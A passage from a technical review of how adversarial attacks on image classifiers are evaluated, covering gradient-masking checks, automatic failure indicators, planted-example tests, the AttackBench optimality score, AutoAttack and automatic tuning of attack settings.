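| White-box attacks do better than black-box attacks | A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack |
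| Random search finds no adversarial examples that the attack missed | Following a useful gradient should work better than guessing |

The unlimited attack is an especially useful check because the evaluator knows in advance what the result should be. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.5 is enough, because changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model must give that grey image a single class, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time.

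One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had failed this check in its own paper. The defence combines several networks, each of which predicts one digit of a binary code for the class. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5. They cited the fall in accuracy at larger ε as evidence that the defence did not mask its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, because the accuracy should have fallen much further.

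The cause was in the code that combined the networks' outputs. It mapped each output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, converted the results to probabilities and then took another logarithm to compute the loss. Rounding errors in these steps corrupted the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and changed the loss, which lowered accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they also targeted each wrong class in turn, added restarts and kept any successful adversarial example found during the attack.

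Carlini and colleagues suggest running random search with a few hundred thousand points on about a hundred inputs. The search can reveal faults in the defence as well as in the attack. Tramèr and colleagues tried random changes on a defence that uses a generative model, and a few thousand attempts per image lowered its accuracy on MNIST to below 50%. The defence relied on random numbers and misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the model made a mistake.

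Carlini and colleagues also ask evaluators to compare attacks input by input. A black-box attack may do worse than a white-box attack on average but still break some images that the white-box attack missed, and those images can show where the gradients fail. If a defence uses randomness, the evaluator should fix the random choices and check that the attack then succeeds. If it doesn't, the attack probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness. An evaluator can also remove the parts of a defence meant to provide security and confirm that the attack breaks what remains.

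Some developers began to treat the absence of the five warning signs as proof that their defence did not rely on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Their example is parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how much to add. Its developers had tested it and reported none of the five signs.

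Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. At ε = 4/255, ten-step PGD left 50.94% accuracy without noise and 60.60% with it, so the noise appeared to add almost ten points. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in all sixteen noisy configurations they tested with averaged gradients, including six based on a transformer.

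The results also suggest why the checklist did not detect the problem. The noise weakened both the one-step and the ten-step attack, but the ten-step attack was still stronger, leaving 60.60% accuracy compared with 71.24% for the one-step attack. Comparing two attacks cannot reveal a fault that weakens both without changing which is stronger. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but they warn that this may not cover every case either.

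Carlini and colleagues say their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences known at the time, including adversarial training, did not satisfy them all.

### Indicators of attack failure

Checklists also work only if evaluators use them carefully, and many evaluators did not. Pintor and colleagues therefore developed indicators that software can compute to detect six kinds of attack failure.

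| Indicator | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the troublesome step with a smooth approximation (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input | Average over random draws or nearby inputs (EOT) |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not one | Return the best point found |
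| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The altered input fools a substitute model but not the real defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

The fourth indicator is an automatic check of whether the attack has converged. Suppose an attack lowers its loss from 5 to 1, and the loss falls by 0.1 over the last ten steps. That is 2.5% of the total decrease, which is enough to trigger the indicator, so the evaluator should run the attack for longer.

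Pintor and colleagues recommend checking the first two indicators on a small sample before the main attack, since masked gradients would make a full run pointless. The evaluator checks the next three after the run, and tests the unlimited attack if the ordinary one is still failing. Applying BPDA, EOT or the fix for silent success is fairly mechanical, but choosing a better loss, or including every part of a complicated defence in the attack, takes human judgement.

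Silent success occurs when PGD passes through an adversarial example, moves away from it, and returns only the last point of the run. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the PGD code of four popular libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks). It affected 23% of the inputs in their copy of the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, and 33% for a defence that transforms images at random.

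They then repeated the evaluations of seven defences on 100 test inputs each, applying remedies based on the indicators. They also tried APGD, Croce and Hein's attack that shrinks its steps when progress stalls, with two loss functions. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
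| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The two versions of APGD differ only in their loss, and neither was reliable. Against defensive distillation, the cross-entropy version left accuracy at 99%, while the DLR version reduced it to 0%. Against the defense in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, which tries to detect adversarial examples, the cross-entropy version reduced accuracy to 3%, while the DLR version left it at 68%.

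Every original attack in the table triggered at least one indicator. No indicator triggered on two evaluations that the researchers considered sound, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. However, most of the seven original attacks were already known to be flawed, and two evaluations are too few to show how often the indicators raise false alarms.

Results on six newer defences show why false alarms matter. APGD left them with 47% to 90% accuracy at ε = 8/255. Without a limit on ε, it failed on two to five of ten sampled inputs for five of the defences, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. The failures show that APGD can get stuck, but it may get stuck when searching a huge region and not when searching close to the image. Pintor and colleagues did not report a stronger attack on any of the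 six defences, so it is unclear whether the accuracies at 8/255 were too high.

A stronger attack may exist even if no indicator triggers. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none. Two indicators still triggered on k-winners-take-all after the remedies. The attack was probably still too weak, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the defence to 0.16%.

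### Planting a known adversarial example

Sanity checks and indicators look for symptoms of a weak attack. Zimmermann and colleagues instead set the attack a problem that has a known solution. Carlini and colleagues had suggested trying new attacks on deliberately broken models, and Zimmermann and colleagues worked out how to build one that closely resembles the defence under test. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

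1. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer. The remaining part turns an image into a list of numbers, called features.
2. Generate random images within the budget, usually 999, and one more at a corner of the permitted region, where every pixel value has changed by exactly ε.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original image and the 999 random images in one class and the corner image in the other. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip this test image.
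4. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from the original image and using the original budget.

The corner image is constructed to be an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none has missed at least one. The attack's score is the share of test images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95 to pass. They also try random changes on the same models. If random changes often succeed, the test is too easy to show much about the attack.

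Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of thirteen defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven evaluations failed. Earlier researchers had already broken eleven of the defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two, whose evaluations had failed the test.

One of these was the curriculum method in the first table of this section. Its original attack scored 0.04, so it missed the planted example (and any others) on 96% of the images. The evaluation code mishandled the model's batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using averages taken from the data. These averages should stay fixed once training ends, but the code kept updating them, so the model changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the averages and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at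 most 1%.

The other defence rejects inputs it judges adversarial. For such defences, the evaluator runs the test twice. In one version, the detector accepts the planted example. In the other, the attack must find an example that the detector rejects, which exposes attacks that ignore the detector. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack that took account of the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

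The test gets harder as the new last layer's boundary between the two classes moves closer to the planted example, because the attack then has fewer adversarial examples to find. Zimmermann and colleagues varied the difficulty for one defence and compared three attacks. PGD left the real defence with 32.32% accuracy, AutoPGD with 8.16% and FAB with 0.71%. As the test became harder, PGD and AutoPGD succeeded less often, while FAB still succeeded every time. On this defence, a researcher could have used a hard enough version of the test to identify the best of the three attacks without the results on the real model.

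The evaluator also chooses how hard to make the test, and this can affect the result. If the test is too easy, any attack passes, and if it is too hard, even an attack that works well on the real defence may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random changes then do nearly as well as the attack, the attack has not passed.

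Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a failed test is a good reason to reject the developers' claim even though it does not show that the defence is weak, just as a reader can reject a proof with a faulty step without disproving the theorem. In practice, critics have usually had to break a defence before others accepted that its evaluation was wrong, which takes much more work. An attack that fails the test may still be strong enough for a particular purpose. Four of the thirteen improved attacks failed it, although they had greatly reduced the accuracy of the real defences.

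Passing the test is also limited evidence, because the two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, random changes broke more than 75% of the test models, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack itself worked, but the developers had mistakenly told it to move each image away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake, which raised the measured accuracy. The test could not catch this error because its models always classify the original image correctly.

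A pass shows that the attack can find an adversarial example in a model with the same features as the defence but a different last layer. The attack may still fail on the real defence, either because its adversarial examples are harder to find or because its original last layer has a fault that hinders the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues reduce the second risk by scaling the new logits to the same range as the original ones, since very large or small logits can make a weak attack fail. Defences without an ordinary last layer need their own version of the test, which may be impossible to build for some designs.

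## Competing definitions of a good attack

Developers usually claim that a new attack is stronger than earlier ones, but some measure strength by the attack's success rate at one perturbation budget, often 8/255, and others by the median size of the changes it finds. Cinà and colleagues point out that developers also compare attacks on different models, with different code and different amounts of computation. Two papers can therefore rank the same attacks in opposite orders even if neither contains a mistake.

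### What each score misses

An attack that slightly exceeds the budget on every image and an attack that finds nothing both have a 0% success rate at a single ε, so an evaluator has to try larger budgets to tell them apart. Cinà and colleagues also warn that researchers may design attacks and defences that do well at the usual ε but worse when the budget changes slightly.

The median change size is the same whether an attack needs slightly larger changes on the harder half of the images or fails on nearly all of them. The mean uses every image, but an image on which the attack fails has no change to measure. If the evaluator leaves those images out, failing can improve the score. An attack that finds changes of 0.1 and 0.5 on two images has a mean of 0.3, while an attack that finds a change of 0.1 on the first and fails on the second has a mean of 0.1.

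A security evaluation curve plots robust accuracy against ε, so it covers every budget at once, and a stronger attack generally gives a lower curve. The area under the curve reduces it to one number. Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest change that the attack finds on image i. It is zero if the model already misclassifies the image and infinite if the attack fails. For N images, the area up to a budget ε₀ is

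area = (1/N) Σᵢ min(dᵢ, ε₀).

The area is therefore the mean change size, with every failure and every change larger than ε₀ counted as ε₀. This removes the reward for failing, but the area now depends on the model's clean accuracy. Suppose a model misclassifies half the images before any attack, and the attack needs a change of 4 on each of the rest. The area is 2 (if ε₀ is at least 4). If a second model classifies every image correctly but the attack needs a change of only 2 on each, the area is also 2. An evaluator cannot sensibly compare or average areas from models whose clean accuracies differ like this.

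None of these scores accounts for how much computation an attack uses. Giving attacks the same iteration limit does not make a comparison fair, because one attack may use two passes through the network per iteration while another runs restarts or searches for its own settings. Counting forward and backward passes is fairer, but it treats the two kinds of pass as equal and leaves out any computation the attack does outside the network. Running time includes all of this computation but depends on the hardware.

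### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues first released in 2024, gives every attack the same limit of 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward and backward passes. It wraps the model in code that counts the passes. When an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but cannot make further progress. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example found so far, which prevents the silent success that Pintor and colleagues warned about.

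Under this limit, a minimum-norm attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per iteration can run for 1,000 iterations. For a fixed-budget attack, AttackBench searches over budgets in ten steps, which leaves about 100 iterations per step.

For every image, AttackBench then takes the smallest change that any of the tested attacks found. Together these changes form an imaginary best known attack, a*, which stands in for the exact minima that nobody can compute on models of this size. Let ρ be the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ the smallest budget at which a* leaves no image correctly classified. The local optimality of an attack a on that model is

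LO(a) = [ρε₀ − area(a)] / [ρε₀ − area(a*)],

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches a* on every image scores 1, and an attack that finds no change smaller than ε₀ scores 0. Subtracting from ρε₀ and dividing puts models with different clean accuracies on the same scale. Global optimality is the average over M models:

GO(a) = (1/M) Σₘ LOₘ(a).

For example, if a model is tested on two images and classifies both correctly, ρ = 1. If the smallest known changes that fool it have sizes 2 and 4, then ε₀ = 4 and ρε₀ = 4. The attack being scored finds changes of sizes 3 and 5. Its robust accuracy curve stays at 1 up to a budget of 3, then drops to 0.5 and stays there up to 4, so its area is 3.5. The curve for a* drops to 0.5 at a budget of 2, so its area is 3. The attack's local optimality is therefore (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 3) = 0.5.

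Now suppose somebody adds a new attack to the benchmark, and it finds changes of 1 and 4.

| | Distances found by the old attack | Best known distances | Area, old attack | Area, a* | Local optimality of the old attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3, 5 | 2, 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 1/2 |
| After | 3, 5 | 1, 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1/3 |

The old attack's score falls from one half to one third, although the attack itself has not changed.

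The formula has another property that is easier to see in a different form. Substituting the expression for the area gives

LO(a) = Σᵢ max(0, ε₀ − dᵢ) / Σᵢ (ε₀ − dᵢ*),

where dᵢ* is the best known distance and the sums cover the images that the model classifies correctly at the start. The image with the largest best known distance sets ε₀, so it adds nothing to either sum. In the example, the attack would score 0.5 whether it found a change of 5 on the second image, a change of 50 or none.

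That hardest image still affects the score through ε₀. Suppose a third image has a best known distance of 100 and the old attack fails on it. If the other two images keep their original best known distances, the attack's score becomes (97 + 95)/(98 + 96), or 0.99. Adding an image on which the attack fails almost doubles its score. Cinà and colleagues intend the penalty to be milder on models that are harder to attack, but ε₀ depends on a single image, so one outlier can make the penalty milder for the whole test set.

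### Results for 102 implementations

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, using the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images. No implementation reached a global optimality of 100%, so each one sometimes missed a smaller change to an image that another attack found.

Four attacks did consistently well: σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD. σ-zero, a minimum-norm attack designed for ℓ0, came closest to a perfect score in that norm. Its local scores on the five CIFAR-10 models average 98.4%, compared with 85.3% for the next best ℓ0 attack. Some of the people who built the benchmark also developed σ-zero or DDN, but the benchmark's code is public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

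The ranking of attacks depends on the score used. The table gives results for ℓ0 attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with a certified defence. Success rates are measured with no limit on ε, and times are relative to σ-zero.

| Attack | Success rate | Local optimality | Queries per image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 100% | 99.3% | 1,996 | 1 |
| VFGA | 98.0% | 94.3% | 191 | 0.3 |
| PGD-ℓ0 | 100% | 86.9% | 1,606 | 16 |
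| FMN | 93.6% | 84.5% | 2,000 | 0.8 |
| PDPGD | 97.9% | 58.5% | 1,994 | 1.2 |

PGD-ℓ0 ties for first on success rate and comes third on local optimality, but it is by far the slowest. It takes sixteen times as long as σ-zero, even though it uses fewer queries. FMN has the lowest success rate but beats PDPGD on local optimality because it finds smaller changes on many of the images where it succeeds. VFGA would be the natural choice for an attacker with only 200 queries, although σ-zero finds smaller changes overall.

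The choice of model matters as much as the choice of score. In ℓ∞, one implementation of a minimum-norm attack called FAB ranked third out of 33 on the certified network and last on a network defended by k-winners-take-all, which masks gradients. On the second network it found an adversarial example for 99.9% of the images, but its local optimality was only 0.6% because its changes to the images were much larger than those other attacks found. FAB had been the best of three attacks on a defence that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, but that result would have been a poor guide to its performance against k-winners-take-all.

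### Different code for the same attack

Evaluators usually take their attacks from a software library, and the library can matter more than the attack. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD had a global optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the ART library had 25.6%. (In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues credit the higher figure to a third library, AdvLib, but AdvLib's scores on the five models average about 81%.)

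The ART version used five restarts by default instead of one. Restarts can't hurt when they are added to the first run, but under a fixed query limit five runs have to share the queries that one run would have had, so each has fewer steps in which to converge. Measuring the success rate with no limit on ε would barely have revealed the problem, because the ART version still fooled each of the five models on at least 94% of the images, though it needed much larger changes.

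An implementation can also work well in one norm and poorly in another. The Foolbox library's version of FMN had the same local optimality as the original code in ℓ1 on all five CIFAR-10 models. In ℓ2, its local optimality averaged 54%, compared with 89% for the original. Cinà and colleagues link a gap on ImageNet between versions of the same attack to their different default losses.

One failure appeared only when the evaluators attacked images in batches. When it attacked one image at a time in ℓ∞, the Torchattacks version of APGD scored about 98.5%, as did the original code. In the main experiments, which used batches of 128 images, the Torchattacks version made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never followed a gradient. Cinà and colleagues report that some library attacks cannot use a different ε for each image in a batch, which AttackBench's search over budgets requires,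 and this may be the cause.

They found five programming errors. Some made an attack crash, for example when it failed to find a starting point or mishandled the class numbering. On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor suggest that faulty implementations may have inflated results in published work. To judge a test, readers therefore need to know the library, its version and any settings left at their defaults, as well as the name of the attack.

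### Objections to the optimality score

An attack that scores 95% came close to the best of the other attacks in the benchmark, but not necessarily to the smallest possible change. The gap between the two is probably largest for defences that need an adaptive attack, because AttackBench contains no adaptive attacks. The clearest case is the k-winners-take-all network, which Tramèr and colleagues broke using about two million gradients per image, at least a thousand times AttackBench's query limit. The best ℓ∞ attack in AttackBench scored 95.8% on its k-winners-take-all network, but it was compared only with other general-purpose attacks under the same limit, and all of them may have missed much smaller changes.

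A moving reference point can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose attack P scores 0.8 and 0.5 on two models, and attack Q scores 0.5 and 0.7. P leads on global optimality by 0.65 to 0.60. Then a third attack is added that finds much smaller changes on the first model, which halves the scores of P and Q there to 0.4 and 0.25. Q now leads by 0.475 to 0.45, even though P still scores higher on the first model and Q still scores higher on the second.

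Cinà and colleagues treat the changing reference as an advantage, because the benchmark can improve as new attacks appear. It stores the results of earlier attacks, so adding a new one means recalculating the scores but not rerunning those attacks. *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, has since turned the procedure into a modular Python package. But anyone who quotes an optimality score needs to give its date and list the attacks used to calculate it, because the same score can mean something different once new attacks have been added.

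AttackBench also ranks attacks as their developers or library maintainers set them up. Cinà and colleagues don't change the code or settings, so that nobody can accuse them of configuring a rival attack badly. This suits the many evaluators who run library attacks with default settings. It is less fair to attacks that work well after tuning, and an attack's best settings can differ between models and even between images. ART's version of APGD scored 25.6%, while another version of the same algorithm reached 90.9%, so the lower score reflects one set of defaults rather than APGD in general.

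AttackBench's limit of 2,000 queries also favours attacks that need fewer queries. SPSA, which estimates gradients from random samples, needs 16,384 model evaluations per step at the sample size Uesato and colleagues chose, so it would not complete one step within the limit. AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks and so excludes SPSA, but the limit also disadvantages slower gradient-based attacks, though less severely.

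Some of the published scores do not seem to follow the formula. An attack that finds no adversarial examples beyond the images already misclassified should score 0, but the Torchattacks version of APGD, which stopped after one forward pass, has a local optimality of 56% to 71% in the ℓ2 results and in several of the ℓ∞ ones. A middling score in these tables therefore doesn't show that an implementation worked. Judging that also requires the success rate and the number of passes.

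### What a formal definition would have to fix

The disagreements between these scores come from choices that most papers make without stating them. A formal definition of strength would have to make them explicit, for example in the form

strength(a) = Agg { s(a, f; T, Q) : f ∈ F }.

Here T is the threat model, F is a set of defended models, Q is a limit on the resources an attack can use, s is the attack's score on one model, and Agg is a rule for combining the scores. Changing any of them can change the ranking of attacks.

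The right score depends partly on the threat model. If all that matters is whether an attacker with a budget of 8/255 succeeds, the right score is the success rate at that budget, and an attack that finds smaller changes has no advantage. Local optimality suits an evaluator who does not know the budget in advance or who wants to compare models across many budgets. Some attacks have no score under some threat models. For example, σ-zero works only in ℓ0.

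It is harder to agree on which defences to use and how to combine the scores. The table gives the local optimality, in percent, of five ℓ2 attacks on AttackBench's five CIFAR-10 models.

| Attack | No defence | Certified defence | Adversarial training, first model | k-winners-take-all | Adversarial training, second model | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 83.2 |
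| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 81.1 |
| PDGD | 97.9 | 82.3 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 96.8 | 91.7 | 82.3 |
| CW | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 | 58.2 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 | 1.2 |

CW has a higher mean than FAB, 81.8 to 75.4, but without the k-winners-take-all network FAB would lead by 94.0 to 82.5. Which attack ranks higher therefore depends on whether the set includes this one network, which masks its gradients. An evaluator who expects to meet such defences should include it, and perhaps several more like it, though someone who works only with adversarially trained models could reasonably leave it out.

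DDN and APGD have the same mean score. DDN scores higher on four of the five models, but APGD's lead on the fifth makes up the whole difference. Counting wins would put DDN clearly ahead of APGD. Ranking by lowest score would also put DDN first, and would put PDGD above APGD even though APGD's mean is higher than PDGD's. The mean suits someone who will use an attack on many ordinary models, while the lowest score suits someone who needs a single attack that never fails badly. Designers of benchmarks for defences face the same choice. MultiRobustBench, which tests models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, has separate leaderboards for average and worst-case performance.

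The compute limit needs a unit as well as a size. In the ℓ0 comparison above, a limit of 200 queries per image would let VFGA finish its usual search but stop σ-zero after about a tenth of its usual iterations. A limit on running time would cut most of PGD-ℓ0's iterations, although its query count is among the lower ones in that table.

If researchers agreed on all of these choices, they would have a definite ranking, but only for the models in F, which by definition do not include a new defence. FAB's ℓ2 scores lie between 86.1% and 97.4% on four of the models, and an evaluator who saw only those scores would have had no reason to expect 1.2% on the fifth, k-winners-take-all.

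## Searching automatically for the best attack settings

An evaluator who cannot rely on an attack's past record has to choose attacks and settings for each new defence, which is slow by hand. Software can do much of this work by removing the settings, tuning them for each model or image, or searching over whole attacks.

### Removing the settings

Croce and Hein designed APGD so that the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations. It is a version of PGD that uses momentum and adjusts its own step size. The first step has size 2ε, which is large enough to cross the permitted region in one move. At each of a series of checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

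- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss
- the attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and its highest loss has not improved since then

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later.

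This rule solves the earlier example, where PGD kept jumping over the only pixel changes that fool the model (those between 2.5 and 3.5). The table shows what APGD does with the same budget of 8 units. For simplicity, the table leaves out momentum and assumes that the loss falls on one side of its peak as fast as it rises on the other.

| Iterations | Step size | Successive changes | Steps that raise the loss |
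|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 16 | 8, −8, 8, −8, … | about half |
| 23–41 | 8 | 8, 0, 8, 0, … | about half |
| 42–57 | 4 | 4, 0, 4, 0, … | half |
| 58–70 | 2 | 2, 4, 2, 4, … | none |
| 71 | 1 | 3 | succeeds |

On real networks, Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD with fixed step sizes. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. With DLR, it reduced average robust accuracy to 48.53%, about two points lower than the best fixed step size did. APGD did worse mainly on models with masked gradients.

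APGD still has internal settings, such as the 75% threshold and the timing of the checkpoints. These were chosen once and kept the same for every model.

### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

A better step size does not help if the loss is wrong for the model or the gradients are useless. Croce and Hein therefore combined APGD with two other attacks in an ensemble called AutoAttack, which runs:

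- APGD with cross-entropy, accepting any wrong class
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same nine classes
- Square Attack, a score-based black-box attack that tries random changes and uses no gradients

Each white-box run uses 100 iterations, and Square Attack uses 5,000 queries. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the tested models, including two CIFAR-10 defences labelled A and B.

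| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 defence A | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10 defence B | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

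Every attack did badly on at least one defence. Cross-entropy APGD almost completely failed on defence A, and FAB broke no images on k-winners-take-all, where the black-box attack did best. The ensemble beat its best single attack on that model because the attacks broke overlapping but different sets of images.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, with the same settings throughout. It found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 models without randomness. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the developers had used 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD. For defences that use randomness, Croce and Hein modified AutoAttack to average each APGD gradient over 20 draws, and it lowered all nine reported figures.

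These results suggest that many published evaluations used weaker attacks than a standard, automatic test. AutoAttack can also overestimate a defence's robustness. It left k-winners-take-all with 18.50% accuracy, although Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack broke that defence almost completely. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

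### Tuning for each model

An evaluator can let a program choose the attack settings for each model instead of fixing them in advance. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) does this for the minimum-norm attack FMN. FMN keeps a budget that it adjusts by a few percent at each step, shrinking it if the current input fools the model and enlarging it if not. After each adjustment, it takes a gradient step and projects the result back within the budget.

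Mura and colleagues made three parts of FMN interchangeable. The loss can be cross-entropy, margin or DLR. The optimiser, which turns gradients into steps, can be plain gradient descent, Adam or AdaMax. Plain gradient descent also needs one of two schedules for shrinking its steps. This gives 3 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 12 configurations, each with numerical settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps.

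Plain gradient descent has four numerical settings, apart from those of its schedule. Trying ten values of each would take 10,000 runs. Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer, because it uses the results so far to decide what to try next:

1. Run the attack on a batch of images with eight widely spread sets of values, and record the median size of the changes found each time.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the median for untried values and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
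3. Try the values with the greatest expected improvement over the best result so far. They may have a low predicted median, or an uncertain one that could turn out to be low.
4. Add the new result and repeat, for 24 further runs.

Tuning one configuration took about 263 seconds on a single graphics processor, including about 240 seconds to run the attack. At that rate, tuning all 12 configurations takes about 53 minutes per model.

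The experiments covered nine robust CIFAR-10 models and three for ImageNet. On the CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 1.9 to 3.9 points lower under the top-ranked configuration than under FMN with its original settings. Gradient descent with the DLR loss and a cosine schedule ranked among the best three configurations on all nine models, but its best learning rate varied almost tenfold, from 0.031 to 0.299. An evaluator could probably reuse this configuration on another model but might need to retune numerical settings such as the learning rate.

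A single FMN run also gives the whole security evaluation curve. On one model, this took about 5 seconds for 128 images, while APGD needed 18 to 20 seconds to search over budgets. These times exclude tuning. At those speeds, FMN would save about 18 minutes on 10,000 test images, which is less than the time needed to tune all 12 configurations.

### Tuning for each image

Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, describe a "best effort mode" that finds the best settings for each image x separately:

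Π* = argmin_Π ‖A(x, Π) − x‖, over all settings Π for which the attack succeeds.

Here A(x, Π) is the altered image that the attack produces with settings Π. The result no longer depends on one group of settings chosen for the whole dataset. With enough computation in this mode, PGD, CW and an attack called BP all reached the same typical change size on an undefended ImageNet network, and differed only in speed.

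The number of runs grows quickly, however. An attack with two settings and ten candidate values for each needs 100 runs per image to try every combination, and eleven such attacks need 1,100. Maho and colleagues call best effort over a whole ensemble "out of reach" for a benchmark that has to be fast.

They chose BP because it converged fastest, and they replaced the search for its main setting with a calculation. BP follows the gradient until the class changes, then shrinks the change while keeping the image adversarial. Its developers had fixed the step size at 0.03, which is too large for images close to a class boundary and too small for images far from one. Maho and colleagues instead estimate the distance to the boundary by treating the loss as linear, then choose the step size α that covers this distance in κ steps:

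α = L(x) / (‖∇L(x)‖ · Σₖ γ(k)), for k = 1 to κ.

In this formula, L is a loss that reaches zero at the class boundary, and the factors γ(k) make later steps longer. For example, the linear classifier from the first section had a score of 0.5 and a gradient of length about 2.24, so the boundary was 0.224 away, and five equal steps to reach it would each be 0.045 long. If the score had been 0.05, the right step would have been 0.0045, and a fixed step of 0.03 would have overshot the boundary on the first step.

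One gradient calculation therefore replaces a search. On a network the estimate is approximate, and it could be badly wrong if a defence masks the network's gradients, because dividing by a gradient close to zero gives an enormous step. The finished benchmark, RoBIC, uses this version of BP and one black-box attack, and takes about 43 seconds per image on a standard ImageNet network.

### Tuning on the test images

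Best effort mode chooses settings using the test images. In most of machine learning this would be a mistake, because a developer who tries many classifiers and reports the one with the highest test accuracy will usually overstate how well it works on new images.

Tuning attack settings automatically is legitimate when the aim is to find failures, because a failure is real however long the evaluator searched for it. If the defence uses randomness, an altered image may have fooled the model only by chance, so the evaluator should test it again with fresh random numbers.

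Comparing two attacks is unfair if only one has had its settings searched. Suppose attacks P and Q are equally strong and each breaks about half of 1,000 test images. P's developer tries 32 settings on those images and reports the best result, but runs Q only once. Each result has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so if the 32 results varied independently, the best would beat the average by about 3.3 points through luck alone. The actual gain from luck would be smaller because all 32 runs attack the same images. P may also gain from settings that really are better, while Q's settings were never searched.

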